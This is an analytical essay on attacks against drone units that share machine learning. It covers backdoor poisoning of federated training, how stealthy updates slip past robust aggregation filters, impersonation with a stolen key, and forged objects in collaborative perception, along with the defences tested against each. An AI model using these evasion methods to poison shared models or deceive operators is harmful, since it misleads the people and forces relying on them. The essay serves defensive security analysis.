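Drones that train a model together all end up running the same one, so an attacker who corrupts what they learn could mislead a whole unit at once, which the *FlyTrap* umbrella could not do. The evidence comes from simulations and from small computers standing in for drones, so it is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how likely it is.

### How drones train one model together

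Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, describe federated learning as a cycle. A fleet of drones could follow it like this:

1. A server sends every drone the current model.
2. Each drone trains its copy on its own pictures. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
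3. Each drone sends back an update, which is the list of changes to the weights. The pictures stay on board.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

Most systems use a weighted average. In slightly simplified form, the formula that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give for it is

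*new model = old model + s₁ × update₁ + s₂ × update₂ + … + sₙ × updateₙ*

Here *s₁* is the first drone's share of all the training examples, and the shares add up to 1. If ten drones have 1,000 pictures each, each drone's update has a weight of one tenth. The server has no access to the pictures, so it relies on the number each drone reports. If one drone reports 9,000 pictures instead of 1,000, its share rises to 9,000 out of 18,000, or half.

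Civilian companies use federated learning mainly for privacy. An army would probably care more about saving radio bandwidth, since a model update can be much smaller than the video used to produce it. Drones over different sectors also see different terrain and camouflage, and each could benefit from what the others have seen.

A swarm out of reach of headquarters can train without a central server. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) studies a version in which each drone exchanges updates only with its immediate neighbours, combines what it receives and adjusts its own model. Changes then pass from neighbour to neighbour over many rounds. An attacker has no central server to seize, but no drone sees all the updates, so none can compare a suspicious update with those of the whole swarm.

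### One dishonest drone among ten

Suppose ten drones have equal amounts of data and train a model with a single weight, so each sends one number. Nine drones send 1, and an enemy controls the tenth. To lower the average to −1, the enemy must make the tenth drone send −19, because (9 − 19) ÷ 10 = −1.

A server can limit the damage with robust aggregation, a way of combining updates so that a few compromised devices cannot move the result far. One method, clipping, forces every value into a permitted range. If the range is −2 to 2, the server treats −19 as −2, and the average is 0.7. The server can also use the median instead of the average. The median is the middle value when the numbers are in order, and here it stays at 1.

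| The tenth drone sends | Plain average | Average after clipping | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −19 | −1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −1,000 | −99.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Both methods fail if the enemy controls enough drones. Four drones that each send −2 bring the clipped average down to −0.2. Five drones that each send −19 bring the median down to −9, halfway between the two middle values.

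Real models have thousands or millions of weights, and the server takes the median for each one separately. Clipping usually applies to the update as a whole. The server calculates the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and, if it exceeds a limit, shrinks every change by the same factor. A clipped malicious update changes the model less, but still in the direction the attacker chose.

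### Why a backdoor can pass the filters

An attacker needs a large update to reverse the average, but may not need one to plant a backdoor. According to *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model with a successful backdoor performs like an unpoisoned one whenever the trigger is absent. A drone might recognise every armoured vehicle except those with a certain pattern painted on the roof. Because the model must still work on all other pictures, much of the malicious update can look like an honest one.

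Honest updates also differ from one another, which makes a false update within their range harder to detect. Suppose the nine honest drones have seen different things and send values from 0.80 to 1.20 in steps of 0.05. Their average and median are both 1.00. The tenth drone, controlled by the attacker, sends 0.80, the same as one of the honest drones. Clipping doesn't change that value. The average falls to 0.98, and the median falls slightly further, to 0.975.

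A shift of 0.02 in one weight would hardly matter, but the attacker can choose the direction of the shift in thousands of weights at once and repeat it in every round. If the shifts made the model worse at recognising ordinary tanks, the honest drones' training would push the weights back. A backdoor may escape this correction because it concerns pictures that the honest drones do not have. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that ties the backdoor to rare examples so that later honest updates are less likely to erase it.

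An attacker can also train the malicious update both to plant a working backdoor and to point in nearly the same direction as an honest update. More emphasis on resemblance makes the update harder to detect but weakens the backdoor. To counter this, Hu and colleagues measure how much the updates differ in each round and adjust their filter to match. They say that robust aggregation cannot completely remove the effect of stealthy backdoors, and their own method still assumes that most participating devices are honest.

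Once the backdoor is in the shared model, all ten drones have it, including the nine that the enemy never tampered with. If three drones film the same marked vehicle, all three can miss it, and merging their views through collaborative perception would not reveal it. Their agreement would make the false picture more convincing than a report from one drone.

### A backdoor in a spoofing detector

The closest test of the ten-drone case concerns false satellite-navigation signals, the kind that may have sent Ukrainian drones into Latvia. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) simulated ten drones that jointly trained a model to tell genuine GPS signals from spoofed ones. Two of the drones poisoned the training. In some of their spoofed examples, they changed one reading, such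 as signal strength, to a normal value and labelled the signal genuine. They also enlarged their model updates and overstated their models' accuracy.

The results depended strongly on how the server combined the updates. The last column of the table shows how large a share of the spoofed signals containing the trigger were accepted as genuine by the finished detector.

| How the server combined updates | Overall accuracy | Triggered signals accepted |
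|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 71.1% | 63.7% |
| Plain average | 69.3% | 87.8% |
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest values) | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from the server's own data) | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Median | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Multi-Krum (averages the updates closest to one another) | 71.1% | 64.3% |
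| Behavioural probing with median | 71.4% | 61.0% |

The detector was poor even without an attack, as the first row shows. It accepted nearly two-thirds of the triggered signals because the normal-looking reading removed part of the evidence. The attack made this much worse but lowered overall accuracy by less than two points under plain averaging, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

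Trusting each drone's own report of its accuracy gave the worst result. The method is meant to give the best drones the most influence, but a dishonest drone can gain influence by overstating its accuracy. Jedrzejczak and colleagues did not run the same attack with truthful reports, so it is uncertain how much of the difference the false reports caused.

Multi-Krum almost cancelled the attack when the researchers set it to expect two dishonest drones. With four, the share of triggered signals that the detector accepted rose 28 percentage points above the honest level. An army would have to choose this setting without knowing how many of its drones the enemy controls.

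In behavioural probing, the researchers' own method, the server takes spoofed signals from a trusted collection, changes one reading at a time to a normal value and checks whether each drone's submitted model still detects the spoofing. If a model misses far more spoofed signals than the others, the server reduces that drone's influence. The method flagged both dishonest drones in every round and almost never flagged an honest one. But the researchers gave the probes the same replacement value as the trigger, which favours the defence. The comparison also becomes unreliable when the drones' data differ greatly, as they would if the drones covered different sectors. All the data came from a single receiver, and the team divided it among ten imaginary drones.

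### Devices forced out of training

An attacker can also damage a shared model by keeping honest drones out of the training. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) at Newcastle University tested this in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, using ten Raspberry Pi computers and eight Nvidia Jetson boards in place of drones. One Jetson acted as the server for the other seven, and a PC was the server for the Raspberry Pis.

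The devices learned to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard research set with 50,000 small training pictures in ten everyday categories. In one version, each device had an even mix of pictures. In another, some devices had far more pictures than others, and the mix of categories varied between devices. Each training run lasted ten rounds. An attacking computer sent forged Wi-Fi messages that disconnected 20 per cent of the devices in round five, 40 per cent in round six and 60 per cent in round seven. It also disconnected 80 per cent of the Raspberry Pis in round eight.

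| Devices | Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | Even | 57.00% | 49.80% | 7.20 |
| Raspberry Pi | Uneven | 55.38% | 39.63% | 15.75 |
| Jetson | Even | 73.40% | 71.10% | 2.30 |
| Jetson | Uneven | 76.27% | 68.41% | 7.86 |

Uneven data made the losses at least twice as large on both kinds of device. If all the devices have a similar mix of pictures, the average from those that remain is close to the average from all of them. If one device has most of the pictures of a certain vehicle, the others can't make up for its loss.

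Sabo and colleagues attribute the Jetsons' smaller losses to their greater computing power. That is doubtful, because the attack on the Jetsons was shorter and never reached 80 per cent. A faster processor also finishes the same training sooner but doesn't make the model more accurate, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways.

The team did not repeat its runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Without an attack, the Jetsons did nearly three points better on uneven data than on even data, the opposite of what one would expect. The 2.30-point loss is smaller than that unexplained gap. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 15.75-point loss on the Raspberry Pis.

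### The loss of two "experts"

In a further test on the Raspberry Pis, the team removed two devices that each held unusually many pictures from one category. One had 2,811 of the 5,000 training pictures in category 1 (56 per cent), and the other had 3,409 of the 5,000 in category 6 (68 per cent). In the usual numbering of the set, these categories are cars and frogs.

Removing the experts lowered final accuracy by 3.61 points from 56.09 per cent. The full group reached 50 per cent by round four, while the reduced group took until round seven to reach about 49 per cent. Sabo and colleagues conclude that removing experts does more harm than removing the same amount of data at random, and warn of "selective blindness" to particular threats.

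The experiment supports this only in part. The two devices held about 31 per cent of all the training data, so removing that much data would probably have lowered accuracy whichever devices held it. The paper gives no result for removing two ordinary devices with the same amount of data, and no separate accuracy for cars and frogs. If the whole loss fell on those two categories, accuracy on them would have dropped by about 18 percentage points, assuming equal numbers of test pictures in each category. Such a drop would be serious if the affected category were enemy air-defence vehicles, and it would barely show in the overall accuracy.

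### A stranger with a drone's key

In a separate experiment, the Newcastle team tested whether an attacker could take the place of a device it had forced offline. They used five Raspberry Pis and a sixth as the impersonator. The connections were encrypted, and each device had to prove its identity with a cryptographic key. The researchers gave the impersonator a copy of one device's key, assuming an enemy could get it from a crashed drone, an insider or a supplier.

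The server allows only one session per key, so it rejected the impersonator while the real device was connected. In round two, the attackers forced the real device offline. The impersonator connected in round three, about 58 seconds after the disconnection, and the server accepted it as a new session and sent it the current model. The server's log showed a routine dropout and no failed login.

The impersonator then took part in training rounds four and five, sending two updates. Sabo and colleagues do not report that either was poisoned. Training loss, a measure of the model's errors, kept falling, from 2.30 in the first round to 1.70 in the fifth, as it would with honest updates. They treat this as confirmation that the server accepted the impersonator's contributions. The team therefore showed that an impersonator could join the training, but did not demonstrate poisoning.

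Even if an enemy never poisons the model, receiving the current version lets them study its mistakes at leisure and design better camouflage or decoys without having to capture a drone.

These tests used no aircraft. Sabo and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a Raspberry Pi and a drone with the same Wi-Fi and training software have the same weaknesses. That is reasonable for the login, but distance, terrain and jamming also interrupt a moving drone's link, which could make the attack harder or hide it better. The network also ran without a standard protection for Wi-Fi management messages that would have blocked the forged messages. Many military drones do not use Wi-Fi at all. Even so, someone with a stolen key could still wait for an ordinary dropout, unless the drone kept its key in a chip that does not release it.

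### A filter for swarms without a server

Where drones exchange updates only with their neighbours, methods that compare everybody's updates are hard to apply. Huang and Yang's filter, TASER, lets each drone decide which parts of its neighbours' updates it needs. It starts by treating an update, which is a long list of numbers, as if it were a sound wave, and breaks it down into frequencies. For a list *g* of *n* numbers, the strength of frequency *k* is

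*G(k) = sum over i of g(i) × cos[(π ÷ n) × (i + ½) × k]*

where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1. A low frequency describes a pattern that changes slowly along the list, and a high one describes a pattern that changes from each number to the next. With four numbers, the list (1, 1, 1, 1) contains only the lowest frequency, (1, −1, 1, −1) is mostly the highest, and (1, −1, −1, 1) lies between them.

Huang and Yang compared 50 honest and 50 malicious devices over 400 rounds. Updates from crude attacks were spread across the frequencies, while those from stealthy attacks were concentrated in a middle band. They attribute this to the stealthy attacker's need to avoid detection. The attacker has to imitate honest devices at low frequencies, which carry most of what those devices have learned. It also has to suppress irregularities at high frequencies, because they would stand out to a filter that looks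 for unusual updates. This leaves the middle band for the backdoor.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sound has a natural order in time, but the order of a network's weights is partly arbitrary. Rearranging the units within a layer, along with their weights, would change the frequencies without changing what the model does. The concentration seen in particular models and attacks may therefore not appear in others.

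TASER uses it as follows. Each drone trains on several small batches of its own pictures and converts the changes from each batch into frequencies. It then gives each frequency a score:

*score = α × (sum of the squared strengths) + (1 − α) × |sum of the strengths|*

The first part is large if the frequency matters in many batches, and the second is large if the batches change it in the same direction. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The drone keeps the top-scoring frequencies and requests only those from its neighbours. It then combines the responses and converts the result back into changes to the weights. Requesting only these frequencies saves bandwidth and keeps out anything malicious in the others.

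Huang and Yang tested the filter in a simulation with 200 devices, 40 of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters. With the filter, the attacks succeeded on less than 20 per cent of the pictures containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the characters. Multi-Krum and similar methods mostly failed against the same attacks, and sometimes did worse than no defence because they classified malicious devices as honest. Multi-Krum had done well against the spoofing attack because the dishonest drones enlarged their updates, which made them detectable.

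The results depend heavily on what share of the frequencies each device keeps. When each device kept 10 per cent, a stealthy attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, part of the backdoor survived, and at 5 per cent the model became much worse. Even a 15 per cent success rate could be enough for an enemy who can send many marked vehicles down a road and needs only a few to get through.

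The experiments did not include an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could try to build the backdoor from the frequencies that honest drones keep, since each drone broadcasts its list of them to its neighbours, including any that are compromised. Honest updates are strongest in those frequencies, so they might overwhelm the backdoor or force the attacker to accept a weaker one. As described, the filter also does not limit the size of the values in the frequencies it selects. An attacker who wanted to ruin the model could send extreme values in those frequencies, so a swarm would also need something like clipping to limit them.

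### How large a share an attacker can hold

The simulated attackers controlled 20 per cent of the devices, a share that critics consider unrealistically large. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against assuming such large shares. Its argument concerns services such as Google's keyboard app, which had about a billion installations and used federated learning to predict the next word. Researchers often assumed that attackers controlled 25 per cent of devices, which for this app would mean 250 million phones.

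Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit on the share of compromised devices at 0.1 per cent for an attacker who can only tamper with the data on devices, and at 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into them and alters their updates. Breaking into phones and keeping control of them is expensive, and a criminal who managed it could make more money from bank fraud. The server also picks only a small sample of phones for each round. If an attacker controls 100 phones out of a million and the server picks 100 each time, only about one round in a hundred will include a compromised phone.

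At these shares, even plain averaging held up fairly well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent with tampered data, and to 82.9 per cent with altered updates. For altered updates on handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. With robust aggregation, the losses were mostly below one point even when the attacker held 1 per cent. Clipping protected the model about as well as more complicated methods. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them close knowledge of such systems but also an interest in showing that they are safe.

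The argument is much weaker for a small military fleet. Shejwalkar and colleagues set a limit of 0.01 per cent for altered updates, equivalent to one drone in 10,000, but one captured drone in a fleet of ten is 10 per cent. A group of ten would also have little reason to leave any drone out of a training round, so the captured one could take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their own attack on clipping became effective at around 10 per cent, a share they dismissed as impractical.

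The paper also covers only attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. According to an appendix, a simple attack with false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, although the same technique does not reduce overall accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered small groups, such as a few dozen banks that train a model together. They thought altered updates were unlikely there because the banks have contracts with one another and professionals maintain their software. A drone unit may be equally small, but an enemy soldier who picks up a crashed drone is not bound by any contract.

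An enemy that captures a drone can take its place in the training only if the electronics are intact and the enemy extracts the key and connects before the owner cancels the key. A drone unit usually notices when an aircraft fails to return, whereas an infected phone keeps working in its owner's pocket. The dangerous period is after the link has dropped, while the unit still expects the drone back, and in the Newcastle experiment less than a minute of this was enough.

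### Newer tests of the sceptical case

Two evaluations from 2026 reach different conclusions about the danger. Chen and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics. They tested six backdoor attacks with 100 simulated devices, from which the server picked ten at random in each round. The devices had uneven data, different computing power and unreliable connections, and the attacker controlled 1 to 10 per cent of them.

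The attacks were much less reliable than under the usual laboratory conditions. Several still worked well on pictures and text, but most did poorly on one of the two sets of tabular records. Some succeeded in one round and weakened in the next. One attack planted its backdoor but damaged the model so badly that an operator would have noticed. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a threat, but that they work in fewer cases and less consistently than earlier research suggested.

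They criticise that research for assuming that the attacker's devices take part in every round. The assumption is unrealistic for phones but close to realistic for a unit of ten drones. In their own set-up, an attacker who controls ten of the 100 devices has at least one selected in about two-thirds of the rounds. Random selection weakens the attack but protects a small fleet very little. Unreliable radio links would interrupt the captured drone too, although an enemy with a stolen key could connect from a place with good reception.

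*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each compromised device prepares its malicious update alone, using only its own data and the models it has received. Malware could therefore infect devices and leave them to act independently. This challenges sceptics who had argued that controlling a fifth of the devices requires constant communication among them, which is resource-intensive and easy to detect.

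With 20 per cent of 50 devices compromised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging fell from 86.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten categories. Accuracy fell by 26 points with the median, 51 with trimmed mean and 22 with Multi-Krum. The attacks lowered the models' overall accuracy and planted no backdoors, so an operator who tested the models would have seen the damage. Mouri and colleagues show that attackers who hold a fifth of the devices do not need to coordinate, but they offer less evidence that anyone could compromise that many.

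In a military fleet, malware might spread through the management system, as it did at KA-SAT. An attacker with access to that system could reach most of the drones, and no method of averaging helps once most of them are compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argued that an insider at an app company who can compromise more than a tenth of the devices can probably control the server too. Robust aggregation is most useful when the enemy controls a few drones but not the system that manages them.

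FLTrust did best in the CIFAR-10 test, losing about 9 points. It needs trusted data on the server, and Mouri and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both object that this conflicts with federated learning's purpose of keeping data private. The objection matters little to an army, which owns all its drones' pictures and can store a checked collection at headquarters. But FLTrust did less well against the backdoor in the GPS detector. Headquarters would also need to guess the trigger to test for that backdoor directly.

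Many operators would have to add such protection themselves. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer a robust method of combining updates, and most rely on plain averaging. Several also support encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects privacy but prevents the server from taking a median or spotting an outlier.

### Whether armies train this way

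Shejwalkar and colleagues name only civilian users: Google for its keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk. It is unclear whether any armed force trains its drones this way in the field. Ukraine's training platform for manufacturers works differently because it shares the pictures themselves.

An army has practical reasons to hesitate. In all these experiments, every picture or signal came with a label. A drone over a forest has nobody on board to confirm that the shape below is a tank, so operators would have to label pictures during or after the flight. A wrong label has the same effect whether it comes from an enemy or a tired soldier. Attack drones do not return, and small reconnaissance drones have little battery to spare for training.

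Reconnaissance drones that return could hand over their pictures on the ground, and headquarters could use those to train the model. People could then check the pictures and remove suspicious ones, which is impossible when a server receives only model updates. But the unit would have to wait longer for an improved model, and the picture store would become a target. If the unit still trains in the air, it can keep using the last model headquarters tested until a new one passes the same tests. Keeping old models would also let it go back to one from before the attack, provided somebody can work out when the attack began.

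## False objects in a picture shared by many devices

Poisoned training gives every drone in a unit the same faulty model. When drones merge their observations through collaborative perception, an attacker can also mislead the unit by sending false observations from a single captured device, without changing any model. Almost all the experiments on this attack use road vehicles, and most take place in simulators. Cars share observations so that each can see past a lorry in front, and researchers can measure the harm when a false object makes a car brake. Drones and ground sensors share observations for much the same reason, but only some of the results apply to them.

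### Raw data, features and finished detections

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages at which cars can merge what they sense. They can exchange raw data, usually the cloud of points from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. They can exchange features, the grid of numbers that a neural network calculates from the points as an intermediate step in recognising objects. Or each car can recognise objects itself and send only its detections, as boxes with a position, a size and a label. Raw data need the most bandwidth and detections the least, so most current research uses features as a compromise.

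The attacker in the study controls one car in the group and has its valid keys. Securing the messages doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker changes the data before the car's software puts it into a protected message. The researchers tested each attack in 300 simulated scenes with three to five cars.

| What the cars share | What the attacker changes | False car inserted | Real car erased |
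|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Laser points around the chosen spot | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | Numbers in the grid around the chosen spot | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | The list of boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

To insert a car into raw data, the attacker calculates where the laser beams would have hit a car at the chosen spot and moves the recorded points there. To erase one, the attacker arranges the points into an odd shape that the recognition model does not classify as a car. Forging features requires a copy of the model, but every participant has one. The insertion figures are slightly inflated because the researchers counted any detection that overlapped the chosen spot.

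When devices share finished detections, inserting a false car takes no skill, because the attacker only has to add a box. Erasing a real one almost never works, because any uncompromised device that detects it still reports it. However, if a compromised device is the only one with a view of a vehicle, it can erase the vehicle by leaving it out of its report. A drone unit that sends labels and positions instead of video is sharing finished detections, so an enemy controlling one of its drones could easily insert a false tank but could hide a real one only where no other drone had a view of it.

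The team also recorded data from three real cars in a mock town built for vehicle tests and replayed it to Apollo, the driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. A fake car crossing the victim's path appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it. When the attacker erased a vehicle coming up from behind, Apollo pulled out and reported a collision.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

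Defences against invented and erased cars check for large contradictions between devices. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes an attack that evades these defences by shifting a real car's position in the shared picture by no more than half a metre in each frame.

The attacker's software simulates what several lidars would record if the car stood at the false position, then uses the shared model to convert the simulated data into features. Honest cars are still reporting the true position, so the software amplifies the forged features to outweigh theirs. A small neural network then corrects the result for the positions of the honest cars. The whole process takes 36 milliseconds, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between frames.

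A single shift of this size is harmless. But the victim's tracking software links successive positions into a path, and its prediction software extends that path, so a few small shifts towards the victim's lane look like the start of a lane change. In a driving simulator, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second. A reversed attack shifted a stopped vehicle's apparent position out of the victim's lane, and the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

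The attack made the victim's software predict a distance of less than 3 metres to the other car in 19 to 50 per cent of scenes in simulated traffic, but in only 7 to 11 per cent of scenes recorded on real roads.

Earlier defences caught at most about 13 per cent of these attacks when the researchers set them to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of clean cases. Two of them, which compare features across the whole scene, caught between 4 and 9 per cent, hardly better than the 5 per cent that random flagging would catch at the same false-alarm rate. The forgery changes less than 0.3 per cent of the grid, so it barely changes an average over the whole grid.

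The best of the earlier defences was CAD, from the 2023 study. Cars using CAD exchange maps of free and occupied ground and look for conflicts. It had caught 91.5 per cent of invented and erased cars with under 3 per cent false alarms. In simulation it caught 47 to 73 per cent of shifts between half a metre and 2 metres. With smaller shifts, the false position mostly overlaps the real car, so there is little conflict to find.

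Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence, PoseGuard, that concentrates on objects that could change how the car drives. If the merged view of such an object differs from what the car's own sensors show, PoseGuard compares only the features that each device sent for that spot. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated traffic at the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, and 49 to 53 per cent on real-road data. The tests covered only this final comparison, on the assumption that the earlier steps had picked out the right object.

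PoseGuard is also weak against forged features that aren't amplified, because it mainly detects the amplification. In tests with larger shifts, these features triggered it only 9 to 15 per cent of the time, yet they still moved the car roughly where the attacker wanted in 42 to 68 per cent of cases. Zhang, Zhang and Mao present this as a trade-off that limits the attacker, but an attacker who can try repeatedly might accept it.

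### What carries over to drones and ground sensors

The attacks that matter on a battalion's map are those that add a false tank or remove a real one. A half-metre shift in an object's reported position can make a car brake, but nobody would notice it on the map. The mechanism is the same for any group of devices that merges observations. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of equations for feature sharing among cars, drones and robots.

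The success rates do not apply directly to small reconnaissance drones. They come from tests with street-level lidars, a few cars close together, ten frames a second and particular recognition models. A small reconnaissance drone usually has a downward-facing camera instead, and it may send a report only when it detects something.

The defences would probably work less well for drones than these results suggest, because cars in the same street see much of the same ground. In the 2023 study, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. A unit with six drones normally spreads them out to watch as much ground as possible, which leaves few places where one drone can check what another reports.

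Fixed ground sensors are closer to the experiments in one respect, because their owner can survey in advance what each should be able to see. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) simulated cars and fixed sensors at junctions, whose reports a central computer combined into a "global operating picture". US Navy and Air Force research offices partly funded this work. The arrangement resembles a headquarters that collects reports from drones and ground sensors, although a sensor that only registers vibrations could not confirm a tank's exact position.

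### Forgeries in the receiver's blind spots

A shared report is most useful when it describes something the receiver cannot see, but the receiver cannot check such a report. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, call this verification asymmetry. Their attack sends the victim true data about places it can see and false data about places it cannot. *GCP* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which the attacking car first behaves normally and works out the victim's blind areas from the data it receives.

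The latest version of Lin and colleagues' attack does not require access to the victim's model, and it almost always got past two consensus-based defences. They also built a defence, STTrust, which tracks objects from frame to frame, checks for any that suddenly appear, jump or vanish, and keeps a trust score for each sender. It rejected more than 90 per cent of their attacks.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao doubt that such forgeries do much harm. In a typical example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim, too far away to affect its driving. This is a good argument about cars, but it does not apply to a commander, who sends a drone over a ridge because nobody else can see behind it. A false tank company there could change the whole plan.

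Tracking objects over time is also less effective at exposing false ones when the attacker is patient. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that chooses when and where to insert an object so that it remains believable from frame to frame. On a battlefield, the attacker could make a false column of vehicles appear to drive into view along a road at an ordinary speed.

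### Trust scores for devices and for single reports

Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, gives every device and every tracked object a trust score between 0 and 1. The central computer compares what a device reported with what it should have seen from its position. MATE estimates where walls and other vehicles block each sensor's view, so a device does not lose trust for missing something it could not see. Devices with low scores have less influence on the shared picture. In its designers' simulations, MATE identified compromised devices with nearly 90 per cent accuracy.

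In October 2026 Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, pointed out that a single score for each device can hide a lie about a single object. A simplified trust score is

*trust = (1 + confirmed reports) ÷ (2 + confirmed reports + contradicted reports)*

Suppose a drone reports 20 objects in every frame, 19 of them real and one invented, and other devices can check them all. After ten frames it has 190 confirmed reports and 10 contradicted ones, so its trust score is 191 ÷ 202, or 0.95. The score is still 0.95 after 100 frames, because the proportion of false reports stays the same. A separate score for the drone's reports about the invented object would be 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08, after ten frames.

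Their estimator, SABER, keeps MATE's scores and can add separate ones. For each device and object, a running total rises when the device contradicts the others and falls when it agrees with them. If the total passes a limit, SABER starts a separate score for that device's reports on that object. It uses only other devices' evidence for this, so a device's own reports cannot support an object it invented. A device's overall trust can then be no higher than its lowest separate score.

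Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 attack cases in simulated traffic, 341 with erased objects and 347 with invented ones. Each scene had three to five vehicles, one of which sent false data, and the attack lasted ten frames, or about a second. The table gives the results for false data about one object. The feature rows use the attack from the 2023 study.

| What the vehicles share | Attack | MATE flags the attacker | MATE flags an honest vehicle | SABER flags the attacker | SABER flags an honest vehicle |
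|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished detections | Erase | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Finished detections | Insert | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Features | Erase | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| Features | Insert | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

MATE caught more of the erasures, but it also flagged many more honest vehicles. It did little better than chance at detecting objects inserted into finished detections. An invented object has no history to lower its credibility, and MATE raises that credibility by counting the attacker's own reports. When Liu and colleagues let SABER count those reports too, it caught none of the insertions at the same threshold.

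SABER did less well against a weaker method of forging features. It flagged 49 per cent of the attackers who tried to erase an object and 56 per cent of those who tried to insert one. Many of these attempts failed to change what the attacker's vehicle reported, so there was often nothing to detect.

The test conditions favoured SABER in some ways. Every place where the attacker inserted an object was visible to at least two honest vehicles. Liu and colleagues also excluded attackers who hide an object by claiming they can't see it. A dishonest drone could do this by reporting that trees cover the road. SABER would probably also miss the half-metre shifts, because it treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap enough. Qingzhao Zhang is an author of the 2023 and May 2026 attack studies and of the SABER paper, so an attack that outsiders designed specifically to beat SABER would be a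 harder test.

SABER also needs time to detect an attacker. When the attacker inserted an object into finished detections, SABER flagged the attacker in 1.2 per cent of cases after five frames, 27 per cent after seven and 100 per cent after ten. For cars, the difference between five and ten frames is half a second. A drone that sent one report every 30 seconds would take about five minutes to send ten, and a single report can leave a symbol on a map until somebody removes it.

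SABER assumes that the computer combining the reports has not been compromised. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the attacker may also control the vehicle that receives and merges the data. For an army, the equivalent would be a break-in at the server that draws the map.

### Eighty correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones

A false alarm rate of 5 per cent can make a detector almost useless when forgeries are rare. Suppose devices report 100,000 objects, of which 100 are forged, and a detector catches 80 per cent of forgeries. It flags 80 forged objects and 5 per cent of the 99,900 genuine ones, which is 4,995. Fewer than 2 in 100 of its 5,075 flags are correct.

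If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each flag, for example by looking at the original image, checking them all takes 42 hours. The table shows what happens if the detector still catches 80 forgeries but raises fewer false alarms.

| False alarm rate | Genuine objects flagged | Share of flags that are right | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.6% | 42 hours |
| 1% | 999 | 7% | 9 hours |
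| 0.1% | about 100 | 44% | 1.5 hours |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 89% | 45 minutes |

Improving the detection rate would help much less. A detector that caught all 100 forgeries would still be right in only 2 per cent of its flags if its false alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks, and concludes that the false alarm rate limits what it can achieve. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's quality while ignoring how rare true cases are.

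Checking every flag would take the operator more time than a unit has, and rejecting every flagged object would remove 4,995 real ones from the map. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. If the operator ignores the flags, the detector gives no protection. The 20 forged objects that the detector missed are also on the map, unflagged.

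A flagged object is still more likely to be forged than one picked at random (1.6 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so an operator with time for only a few checks should start with flagged objects. The unit can shorten the list further by checking only the flagged objects that would change a decision, much as PoseGuard does for cars. For example, an officer about to send a supply column down the east road needs to know about the flagged objects along that road and can leave the rest for later.

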